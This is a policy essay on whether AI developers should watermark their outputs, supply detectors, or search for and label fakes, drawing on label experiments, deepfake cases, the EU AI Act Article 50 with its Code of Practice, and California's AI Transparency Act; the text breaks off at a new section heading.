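In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, with six posts for each combination, and participants said whether they believed each claim. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every generated image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts.

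Labels helped slightly with the posts that lawmakers worry about most, which are false claims with AI images. The chance that a participant correctly rejected one was 84.9% with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. The true claims with AI images were somewhat artificial, because the researchers found too few real examples and rewrote the captions of false posts instead.

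Larger experiments found similar effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, in which labels on political news posts made people less likely to believe or share them, even when the claims were true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of 3,861 British adults rated a news article as less accurate if it carried an AI label. Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang got a more alarming result when they asked 433 people to rate posts about food safety and disease in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, labels lowered trust in the true posts and raised it in the false ones. Basing policy on the increased trust in false posts would be unwise for now, since Höltervennhoff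 and colleagues found the opposite for false claims in a sample three times as large.

Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six real photographs and six AI-generated or altered images, and asked whether the events in them had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.091. Seeing labels on some images raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

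These two figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes must carry labels before labelling does more good than harm. If a share p of AI images has labels, the average change in how authentic AI images seem is −0.091p + 0.019(1 − p). This is zero when p is about 17%, and below that the false reassurance about unlabelled fakes outweighs the warnings on labelled ones. The true threshold may be lower, because much of the reassurance was about real photographs, where it is welcome. For unlabelled AI images alone, the effect was 0.011 (not statistically significant), which would put the threshold at about 11%. But the calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful and assumes that the reassurance stays the same however many images carry labels. If most of the labelled images are harmless ones, such as cartoons, and fraudsters don't label theirs, people could be worse off even when a high share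 of images is labelled.

Knowing that a video is fake doesn't always stop it from influencing people, either. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional local official who seems to admit taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% of viewers judged him guilty because of the video. When a notice beforehand identified the video as a deepfake, 47.1% still did. In a later experiment, with a vegan influencer who appears to confess to eating meat, the figures were 87.5% and 56%. About half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some of them may have treated the video as part of a made-up story and answered within that story. However, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*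 (Petrova, 2026) describes a separate study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

The warning in the bribery experiment still cut the share of viewers who were fooled by nearly half, which is a large benefit for one sentence of text. False positives matter too, because a wrong label could help a guilty politician. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the same warning on a real video of the confession, the share of viewers who judged the official guilty fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

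Labels may not make written arguments any less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. This is disappointing if labels are meant to weaken propaganda, but the readers weren't obviously mistaken, because an argument is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it. Origin matters much more when somebody offers a recording as evidence that an event took place.

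None of these experiments tested the people Knott and colleagues mainly had in mind, such as a teacher or reporter who uploads a suspicious item to a detector. The participants were scrolling through posts or reading what researchers gave them, and they saw labels whether they wanted them or not. A teacher or reporter already has a question, and can follow up the detector's answer by talking to the student or calling the candidate's office. The premise is more plausible for them, so it supports a duty to supply a detector more strongly than a duty to have everything labelled. Labels on realistic fakes of real events still seem worthwhile if enough of those fakes will carry them. There is also public demand for labels. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not.

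### The developer can do it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This often means placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whether or not that party did anything blameworthy. Who bears the cost would matter less if everyone could bargain freely, because potential victims could pay the cheapest avoider to take care. But a million listeners can't negotiate with a voice company about a recording that doesn't exist yet, so legislators or courts have to decide who bears the cost.

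The political consultant could have avoided the harm from the fake kitchen recording at no cost by not making it. But Calabresi's test is of little use here unless the law can influence the party it selects, and an anonymous deceiver may be impossible to find. Listeners could protect themselves only by distrusting every recording, which would be a heavy burden. The developer can mark each file automatically at very little cost. It also holds the key, so in most current schemes nobody else can look for the mark without the developer's help.

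Knott and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developer has another advantage, which is that it can see the user's prompts, while outsiders see only the finished text. It can therefore tell whether somebody asked for an article from scratch or pasted in their own to be tidied up, and it can leave the mark out in the second case. Developers also have their own reason to build detectors, since models deteriorate when trained indiscriminately on AI output. But a private tool is enough for that purpose, and a firm that fears losing customers to rivals that don't mark their output may prefer to keep its detector private.

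The obvious alternative is to make platforms responsible. A developer that receives a request for a picture of a flooded hospital can't know whether the picture will illustrate a disaster-planning leaflet or a false news report. The platform can see the caption, the account and how fast the post is spreading, and it can act while people are still viewing the post. On this view, the platform is the cheapest cost avoider because it can deal with the few harmful items and ignore the rest.

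Both sides have a point, because developers and platforms are good at different tasks and need each other. Suppose a developer spends $1 million a year marking its outputs and running a detector, platforms spend another $500,000 checking for the marks, and together they prevent $4 million of harm. If no platform checked for the marks, almost all of the developer's $1 million would be wasted. Without marks to check for, platforms might have to spend $6 million on forensic tools to prevent the same $4 million of harm. The cheapest solution is for the developer to mark its outputs and platforms to check for the marks, and a rule that binds only one of them may achieve very little.

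This premise therefore strongly supports the duties to mark outputs and to supply a detector. It counts against making the developer search for its outputs or ensure that they are labelled where people see them, since the platform can do both more easily once it can read the marks. The premise doesn't imply that users should be left to label their own posts. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that people responded less to posts with AI labels, particularly when the posts were emotional, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that such losses could discourage users from disclosing their use of AI. An earlier experiment cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no loss of engagement, so the size of the deterrent is uncertain.

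### The developer creates the risk and profits from it

A company that sells a voice generator makes it easier to impersonate people, and it keeps the subscription fees while other people suffer the consequences. It seems fair that the company should pay for some of the precautions. There is also an economic argument that if the price of a product leaves out the harm it does to strangers, the company will sell too much of it and spend too little on making it safe.

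But the consultant wrote the script, chose the victim and lied about where the recording came from. People have long forged letters on word processors and staged misleading photographs, and nobody expects the makers of word processors or cameras to track down the results. It isn't clear why the developer of a voice generator should have to.

One difference is how much the tool contributes. A word processor supplies none of the words in a forged letter, and a camera needs something in front of it to photograph. The voice generator supplied the candidate's voice, which made the lie believable. It also lets people with no skill make a fake like this in minutes and repeat it thousands of times. The other difference is that a hosted generator makes each file on the company's own computers at a customer's request, while a camera maker has no contact with a camera after selling it. A closer comparison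 might be a professional impressionist who records any script that strangers send in. Most people would blame the customer for a fraud, but they would still expect the impressionist to be able to confirm afterwards having made the recording.

The comparison with ordinary tools becomes stronger as word processors and phone cameras gain generative features. The sensible response is to attach the duty to the function, so that a word processor's developer is responsible for detecting text produced by its "write this for me" button but not text corrected by its spellchecker.

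Knott and colleagues suggested in 2024 that somebody who posts a fully AI-generated item is disseminating it rather than expressing it, so restricting the post may not limit their freedom of expression in the usual way. This seems wrong in many cases. A person who asks for a cartoon mocking a minister and posts it is plainly using it to say something, as they would be if they shared somebody else's cartoon. And if users are responsible enough for their outputs to deserve protection, they should also take most of the blame when they use those outputs for fraud.

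Profit is also a poor guide to how much a developer should pay. The voice company may have earned only a few dollars from the consultant, however much the fake affected the election, and a university that gives away an image model may earn nothing. The premise is a reason for developers to pay for marks and detectors as a normal business expense. It gives some support to holding developers responsible for harm, especially if they skipped cheap precautions, but much less to making them pay in full for every fraud their customers commit. It adds nothing to the case for searching, because it has no bearing on whether anyone could find an output once it is circulating.

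### The duty would reach enough of the harm

Anyone who wants to avoid marks can use an open-weight model and remove the marking step, or have an open-weight model rephrase marked text from a commercial one. If the most harmful users do this, developers will mark millions of harmless items, such as birthday cards and holiday pictures, but miss the fraudulent content.

How serious this is depends on which tools deceivers use, and the evidence is patchy. Some political fakes, including the Biden call, were clearly made with ordinary commercial services. For sexual deepfakes, open models matter a great deal. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making images of particular people, mostly women, with open-weight image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. These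 downloads suggest that tools for making unmarked images are easy to find, though they don't show how many abusive images were made.

The public often never learns which AI tool was used in a fraud. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues, and press reports did not identify the software. Many frauds also happen in live calls that nobody records, so there may be no file to check.

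Deceivers don't need the best tools, either. Clark and Lewandowsky made their bribery video with DeepFaceLab, a free face-swapping program. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 people and found that the deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and, in some cases, reduced voting intention by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than plain text making the same claims.

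Even good figures on current use would overstate the reach of the duty, because some people will switch tools once marking is universal. If 60% of harmful fakes come from commercial services today, half of their makers move to unmarked models, and platforms read 70% of the remaining marks, about 21% of harmful fakes would be labelled. That is only a little above the 17% at which labels began to do more good than harm in the calculation from the German experiment, so with slightly worse assumptions they would do more harm than good.

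One reply from supporters of the duty is WITNESS's proposal to build marking in during training, which would leave no separate step to delete. This would stop casual users from removing the mark, but someone who can retrain a model may be able to train it out. In 2023, Knott and colleagues observed that most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If the developers of those few complied, and their licences required everyone downstream to keep the marking, much of the open ecosystem would comply by default. Knott and colleagues also suggested disguising the marking code to make it hard to remove.

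WITNESS's proposal to place duties on the sites that host models looks more promising. The add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues counted were mainly on one site, Civitai. If a law required such sites to remove tools for undressing real people and to check that general models keep their marks, regulators would have only a handful of companies to supervise. Copies would still circulate elsewhere but be harder to find and use.

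In 2024, Knott and colleagues went much further and called for a ban on the open release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Better detection is not a sufficient reason for such a ban, though there may be other good reasons. The ban would deprive researchers and small companies of models they can study and adapt. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded, or stop developers in countries without the ban. The homemade deepfakes also suggest that people can do a lot of harm without a frontier model.

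The most convincing reply is that the duty can be worthwhile without stopping determined deceivers. Many people use whatever is easiest, and some of them won't bother to remove the marks or won't know they are there. A good deal of deception is also accidental. Somebody generates a picture of a shark in a flooded street as a joke, a stranger reposts it without the caption, and soon people are sharing it as news. Nobody has tried to remove the watermark, so a platform could still find it.

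Reach matters less for a cheap duty than for an expensive one. Marking costs so little per item that catching even a modest share of harmful content can justify it, and a detector that people consult when they have doubts is almost as easy to justify. Searching the internet is far more expensive and would mostly find content from people who weren't hiding anything. Labelling falls in between, because low coverage can make it harmful as well as wasteful. A duty to answer for harm reaches only developers whom a victim can identify and sue, which generally excludes whoever made an altered open-weight model.

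### Authenticating genuine content instead

Honest people could mark authentic media if deceivers won't mark their fakes. A camera can sign a photograph when it takes it, editing software can add a signed record of each change, and a newspaper can publish the picture with the record attached. C2PA, the metadata format that many AI developers use, was also designed for this. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" on videos with the right metadata.

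This approach needs no cooperation from deceivers, so open-weight models don't defeat it. It also addresses people's tendency to doubt accurate information. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 67 papers which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. They recommend looking for ways to certify authentic and credible information alongside labels on AI content. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to an earlier fact-checking experiment in which a "verified" label on true headlines removed the extra trust people had placed in unlabelled ones.

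But authentication only works if cameras, editing programs, websites and apps all preserve the record, and many currently lose it. Until that changes, most genuine content will be unsigned, so if the public learns to distrust unsigned content, it will distrust most genuine content. This may do the most harm to people who have old phones or can't safely reveal who they are. Knott and colleagues say that a workable scheme would need a way to certify that a person made something without disclosing which person. People can also cheat by photographing a fake on a high-quality screen with a signing camera, which produces a valid record for the new photograph even though it shows a fake. The problem is worse for text, since a student can simply retype a chatbot's essay.

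Authentication is most useful for content that a known source wants people to trust, such as a press photograph or a government announcement. It would not have helped much with the kitchen recording. People expect a leak to come from an anonymous source on an ordinary phone, so a missing signature would not have surprised them. The candidate also could not have produced a signed recording of a conversation that never took place. A surviving watermark would have been direct evidence that the voice was synthetic.

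Knott and colleagues are therefore right to treat authentication as an addition to detection by developers, not a replacement for it. But where news organisations and camera makers can vouch for what is genuine, there is less to gain from making AI companies look for every fake, which further weakens the case for a duty to search. The case for marking is hardly affected, because a platform that reads signed metadata from cameras can use the same software to read it from image generators.

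## Laws that require developers to mark outputs and supply a detector

The European Union and California now impose the two least burdensome duties on developers, which are to mark outputs and to supply a detector. Both sets of rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but California's cover only large developers and exclude text. Neither law requires developers to search for their outputs. California and China separately impose duties on platforms.

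The EU rule closely resembles the one that Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed in 2023, and Pedreschi later helped lead the group that wrote the detailed requirements for developers. But the EU requires a mark, while the proposal would have accepted a private log. The EU has also given an answer of sorts on how reliable a detector must be, though finding it requires reading four documents.

### The Act, its amendment, the Code and the Guidelines

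Only the AI Act and its amendment are law. Article 50(2) of the June 2024 Act requires outputs to be marked and detectable. The 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, changes only the timing of these duties. It gave systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the European Commission found the Code adequate in an opinion issued on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion a day later. A developer that signs the Code can point to it when an authority asks how the developer complies, although signing is not conclusive proof. A developer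 that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities some other way. The Commission suggests that such firms compare their own measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) set out its interpretation of the Act. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but delayed formal adoption until it had all the translations. By 5 November, the Guidelines' web page listed them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. They are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. A developer that relies on an exemption in the Guidelines therefore runs a small risk that the court will not find that exemption in the Act.

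### Article 50(2), clause by clause

The article applies to "providers of AI systems", meaning anyone who puts a system on the EU market or into service there under their own name, whether paid or free and wherever they are based. Many providers are not AI companies. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, for example, have both signed the part of the Code for providers, presumably because they offer their own AI tools.

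The European Commission does not exempt complete systems released under open-source licences from the marking duty. But a firm that releases only an open-weight model under such a licence, with no application around it, has no duty to mark anything, though the Commission encourages it to build marking in. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product. EU law therefore does not follow WITNESS's proposal to start with the firm that first releases the model. A political consultant who ran the bare model on a laptop might technically become the provider of a new system, and so have to mark its outputs under Article 50(2), but someone committing fraud is unlikely to comply.

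The requirement applies only to systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content". The list is complete, but each category is broad. A video with a soundtrack needs marks in both the pictures and the sound, and content that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic. An email written by an AI agent is covered, but the agent's web requests and intermediate reasoning are not.

The provider must then ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Both are required, and the European Commission expects a matching means of detection for every kind of mark a firm uses. A developer that watermarks its images but keeps the only detector to itself, as Google and Meta seemed to be doing in September 2025, would now be breaking the law. The mark can be very simple, since it has to show only that the content is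 artificial, not its full history. The Commission says data protection law rules out using marks to process information about who created the content.

Article 50(5) requires that people receive this information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For marks and detectors, the European Commission defines "first exposure" as the moment when somebody who wants to verify an item opens the detection tool. This avoids a literal reading, under which the developer of the voice generator would have to tell a million strangers that the kitchen recording was synthetic as they pressed play, which no developer could do. Under this definition, the developer meets the requirement if the tool is available and gives an answer that people can understand. It doesn't have to look for its outputs, track where they go or warn anyone who hasn't asked.

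This result is sensible, but it is an odd use of the word "exposure", since a listener who believes the recording is real never reaches that moment. The Guidelines also aren't entirely consistent. In a later passage on all the transparency duties, the Commission describes exposure as any moment when a person is reasonably likely to come across the output and notice the disclosure. If the Court of Justice preferred this more natural meaning, the duty to supply a detector would start to become a duty to label outputs wherever they appear, which developers could not do without the platforms' help.

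### "As far as this is technically feasible"

The second sentence of Article 50(2) requires a developer's marks and detector to be, together, reliable, robust, effective and interoperable. Under the European Commission's definitions, they are reliable if they correctly distinguish the system's outputs from other content under normal conditions, and robust if they still do so after ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. They are effective if people can use them to make that distinction themselves, and interoperable if they work across different firms' systems.

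No text watermark fully meets that description, and the theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests that none could withstand every attack. The sentence goes on to require these qualities only as far as is technically feasible, and developers could not obey it otherwise. It also lets them take into account the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

"State of the art" here means accepted good practice, so a developer doesn't have to invent a better watermark or adopt one that exists only in a research paper. But a shortage of engineers is no excuse, because the European Commission treats feasibility as objective, regardless of a particular firm's resources. Cost can excuse weaker marking only in narrow cases where stronger marking would achieve little. The Commission's example is a car's built-in navigation system, which can rely on metadata alone if technical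 barriers stop its output from leaving the car.

The same sentence therefore requires very different results for different media. Good image watermarks survive harsh editing, so an image company whose marks vanish when somebody crops a picture is probably in breach. A chatbot company whose detector misses most short passages may well comply if accepted practice is no better. The standard also rises even if the law doesn't change, because the Commission expects developers to keep up with the state of the art. A firm that installs the best watermark available in 2026 and never updates it could be in breach by 2029.

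The fake Biden call shows how a dispute over feasibility might go. If ElevenLabs's public tool had missed the call under today's law, the company could have argued that recognising a noisy recording was beyond the state of the art. But the same classifier did far better after Pindrop cleaned up the audio, so an authority could have replied that a better result was feasible and probably cheap.

Read strictly, the words about feasibility limit only how good the marks and detector must be, and don't excuse anyone from marking. But the Commission allows live content in a video game or virtual-reality session to go unmarked if marking isn't feasible, nobody records or passes on the content, and the people who see it know that AI made it.

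### Content that needs no mark

Source code, including its comments, is exempt from Article 50(2), as are database queries and configuration files. The European Commission reasons that the article exists to help people recognise what AI has made, while code is for computers to run. The exemption makes little practical difference because watermarks work badly on code, but it does mean that developers don't have to make malicious programs traceable.

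The Commission leaves out other material on similar grounds, such as single words, image captions and messages that only machines will read. The intermediate pieces of a film or game need no marks as long as the finished output has one. Industrial output is also exempt, but only if it is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations will see it, and the firm doesn't intend it for outsiders and has safeguards against misuse. A pump design that stays with the factory's engineers needs no mark, but the firm loses the exemption if its sales staff put the design in a brochure.

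Article 50(2) does not explicitly include any of these exemptions. Its three exceptions cover assistive tools for standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

The exception for minor alterations is the hardest to apply. The European Commission counts colouring a black-and-white film, transcribing a conversation and deleting a background as minor. Summaries, face swaps and realistic speech in a particular person's voice all need marks. But deleting a background can change what a photograph appears to show. For example, removing the empty square from a photograph of a politician's speech hides the lack of an audience. The Commission also says that removing people or objects requires a mark if it changes the meaning, but software can't reliably judge this for every edit.

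The safest course for a developer is to mark almost everything its generative tools create or edit. So many lightly retouched photographs would then carry marks that people would learn less from the mark on any one picture. The Code encourages signatories to record the type of edit in the metadata, which would help, at least while the metadata stays attached.

### What signatories of the Code must do

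The European Commission's Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio and video, because the drafters concluded that no single technique could meet all four requirements. Text in a PDF or Word document also needs both, since those files can carry metadata. Text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code requires no watermark on text of fewer than 200 tokens, a threshold the drafters expect to fall as methods improve. They credit current watermarks with "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, but that overstates their reliability if the published method misses three passages in five.

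The Code deals with this weakness by limiting who may use the detector. Signatories must offer free detection, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the outputs. For watermarks in free-form text, however, they may restrict access to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, until more reliable methods become standard. This seems a reasonable compromise, because an employer who checked one short job application would usually get an inconclusive result and occasionally one that wrongly identified it as AI-generated. But it also means that developers must watermark vast amounts of text for the benefit of a fairly small group.

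A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of items, if its detector is expensive to run. It must still give free and unlimited access to authorities, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers. Signatories must indicate, where feasible, whether each result rests on metadata, a watermark or some other technique. A user can ask for a signed copy of the result, with the time and a digest of the file, which would help a newspaper prove later what the tool returned.

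Forensic detection is optional, and signatories may restrict it to experts as well. They may also keep logs or fingerprints, but those that do must record only outputs and give users control over what they store and for how long. The Code creates no general duty to keep prompts or monitor conversations.

A signatory may replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and still recognises older content. It has to give the authorities confidential access only if it shuts down its own tool without a replacement.

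Part of the Code covers marks added by other firms. When a user uploads a file with provenance metadata and asks for changes, the signatory must do its best to keep the existing marks. It must also forbid users to remove them, although for an open-source system it is enough to recommend against removal in the documentation. Signatories may not market tools for removing marks, but this rule doesn't apply to firms that haven't signed.

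The Code requires signatories to achieve "a high level of reliability" and demonstrate low error rates, but the European Commission gives no figure for either. Until there are recognised benchmarks, firms may use their own tests, subject to review by the authorities. They must report accuracy for content of different lengths and kinds, so they can't test a detector only on long essays. Where feasible, marks should also survive an ambitious list of ordinary changes, including paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and translation into another language and back.

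The biggest gap in the 2023 proposal therefore remains. The drafters had some reason to set no figure, since a single one would be too strict for text or too lenient for images, and any figure would date quickly. But they could have set separate figures for each medium, and the European Commission already plans to review the Code at least every two years. A limit on false positives would be the most valuable, because the people it protects have no dealings with the developer and no say in how it tests its detector. Without any figures, developers can't be sure they comply, and critics will struggle to show a violation.

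### One detector or dozens

A reporter with a suspicious clip usually doesn't know which company's system might have made it. Signed metadata already has a common format that any compatible tool can read, but watermarks do not, so the reporter may have to try one detector after another. Knott and colleagues wanted a single tool that would query them all. Signatories of the Code have until 2 February 2027 to provide something like it, and the European Commission lets them choose how:

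- They can adopt a standard way of sending queries, so that one checking tool can pass an item to the relevant firms' detectors and interpret the answers.
- They can put a publicly readable signpost in the content, which shows which detector to use.
- They can build a shared detector that any other signatory may join.
- They can use another method that works comparably well.

A signpost would save the most effort, because the checking tool would need to contact only one detector. But anyone who can read a signpost can also check whether they have removed it, so the Code requires that the signpost not weaken the hidden watermark. If the tool instead queried every firm, it wouldn't depend on a signpost surviving, but it would send a private file to many companies at once unless it sent only a condensed description of the file.

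If half the signatories choose signposts and the other half a shared detector, the reporter will still need something that handles both. The Commission expects firms to switch to common standards as they emerge. For now, the deadline should leave the reporter with fewer tools to try, but probably still more than one.

### Dates, fines and signatories

The marking and detection rules have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Nobody has to mark content generated before August, and older systems could lawfully produce unmarked files until December, so a lot of unmarked content from commercial services will keep circulating for years.

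The authorities' powers to enforce Article 50 also took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, do most of the enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems that a firm has built on its own general-purpose model, and these should include the best-known chatbots. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain. The transition period for older systems has only just ended, so it is too early to judge how strictly the authorities will apply words like "robust".

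The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for turnovers above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. The European Commission says that authorities may reduce a fine if the company followed the Code.

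The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, last updated on 18 November, has 266 organisations, of which 103 have signed the part on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the voice company Resemble.ai and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. They do not include ElevenLabs, the image company Midjourney, xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These four have the same legal duties as other developers if they offer systems in the EU, but they have not promised to meet the February deadline. A tool that connects the signatories' detectors may therefore leave out some of the systems that a reporter most needs to check.

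### California's AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, and a later law moved its start from January to August 2026. This section describes the 2024 text. SB 1000, a 2026 bill, proposed amending the Act, so the current wording may differ.

The Act applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. It exempts services that offer only games, films, television or similar experiences that their users did not create. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its duties cover only images, video and audio, so developers don't have to mark text under the Act. There is a reasonable case for leaving out short texts, because a watermark reveals little about them. The case is weaker for long reports, where detection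 can work quite well.

A covered developer must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that its system creates. The disclosure must give the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent website. The EU's Code, by contrast, only encourages signatories to name themselves and their systems. The developer's own tool must be able to detect the disclosure, which must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". As in Europe, this applies only as far as is technically feasible.

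A firm could match the unique identifier with its own records to find out which customer had made a file. That would be useful to an investigator, but the European Commission doesn't want marking and detection to involve information about the creator. A developer that uses one mark worldwide would have to make sure that the identifier refers only to the file and can't be used to identify the customer.

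The developer must also offer users the option of including a visible or audible disclosure, such as a caption on an image or a spoken notice in a recording. The EU's Code only encourages developers to offer this option.

The detection tool must be free, and people must be able to upload a file or paste a link to one. Other software must also be able to query the tool, so that a newsroom, for example, could build it into its own systems. The tool shows the information about the system contained in the disclosure, but no personal information. The developer must collect feedback on how well the tool works and may limit access in response to demonstrable security risks. Like the European rules, the Act sets no minimum accuracy. A tool could therefore meet all these conditions and still fail to detect most altered copies, and the clause on removal would be the only ground for objecting.

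The Act goes further than Article 50(2) on licensing. A developer that licenses its system to another firm must require it, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This could work well for a voice company with fifty business customers, but it works poorly for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't know who most of its users are and revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy.

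Penalties are modest by European standards. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation. A single breach lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. A firm with billions in revenue might regard that as a minor expense, though the total could be much larger if a court treated each unmarked file as its own violation.

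### The kitchen recording under both laws

Suppose the voice generator that the political consultant used is available in both California and the EU, and has five million monthly users. Both laws apply to its developer, and the Commission names realistic speech in a particular person's voice as content that needs a mark. The consultant's download therefore carries a watermark and, if the developer follows the European Code, signed metadata. California's law also requires the developer to offer a spoken notice, which the consultant declines.

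Only the watermark might survive the re-recording in the kitchen, and under the Code it should, if feasible. If it does, a reporter who correctly guesses which company's system made the voice can upload the clip to that company's detector or, under California's rules, paste a link to the post. The Californian disclosure would also show which version of the system made the voice and when, which would be useful if the candidate was on live television at the time. Neither law allows the detector to reveal the consultant's name.

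If the watermark doesn't survive, the developer hasn't necessarily broken either law. A European authority would have to ask whether other audio watermarks in general use would have survived the same treatment. In California, a court would have to decide whether a more durable disclosure was technically feasible. Independent tests could answer both questions, although re-recording in a noisy kitchen is much harder to standardise than MP3 compression.

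Changing the size of the firm or the kind of content makes the two laws diverge:

| Output | EU, if the firm follows the Code | California, under the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice from a service with 5 million monthly users | Signed metadata, watermark, free detector | Hidden disclosure, free detector, option of a spoken notice |
| The same voice from a service with 300,000 monthly users | The same duties, but the firm may charge heavy users of a costly detector | No duty |
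| A 600-word chatbot article in a chat window | Watermark, with a detector that the firm may restrict to experts | No duty |
| The same article exported as a PDF | Signed metadata and watermark | No duty |
| A computer program | No duty | No duty |

The second row matters most for this kind of fraud. A consultant can easily choose a smaller voice service that can clone a candidate's voice well enough to fool voters. California's threshold spares new firms the expense of building a detector, but marking each file costs little, and companies could share a detector, as the EU's Code allows. Requiring every commercial service to mark its outputs, and only the larger ones to run their own detectors, would address more of the harm at little extra cost.

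Whether an output is marked may also depend on where the customer is. A firm could mark only what it makes for European customers, as OpenAI seems to be doing with text. A consultant in New Hampshire would then receive an unmarked file unless another law required a mark. California's requirement is not limited, on its face, to files made for people in the state, so fakes seen by voters in other states may carry watermarks because of it.

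If the developer never marked the recording, the candidate can ask California's Attorney General to sue or, if the service is on the EU market, complain to a European authority. Either could lead to a penalty for the developer, but the candidate would receive none of the money.

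## Searching for and labelling content where it appears

A detector that checks only what people submit would have done little for the candidate in the kitchen recording, because a million people heard the clip before anyone had reason to check it. The strongest duty would require the developer to search for its outputs wherever people post them and make sure that everyone who came across one saw a notice. No major jurisdiction requires this of developers. China, India and California all give most of the work to platforms, largely because it would be very hard for a developer to do.

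### What the developer would need

A developer can check a post only if it can obtain the file. It could use a crawler, a program that copies web pages, but social networks generally forbid crawling, block it where they can, and show much of their content only to logged-in users. The law could require platforms to give developers access to uploads, but then a small AI voice company would receive a copy of everything a network's users post. Developers could also give their detectors to platforms, which is by far the most practical option, but the platforms would then be doing the searching instead of the developers.

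The developer would also have to check every post, including holiday videos from people who have never used AI, because it can't tell in advance which ones contain its outputs. If someone cropped a clip and reposted it, the developer would have to check the new copy too.

Private messages are a worse problem. The kitchen recording would soon reach family chats, where people trust whoever sent it. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so neither the company running the service nor a developer can search them. A law could exempt private messages and accept that the search will miss them. Otherwise, every phone would need software that inspects people's private conversations by checking files before encryption or after decryption.

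A developer that finds its output on a platform still needs the platform to label it, because only the platform can display a label, keep it attached when people share the post, and remove it if the label turns out to be wrong.

### Twenty million videos a day

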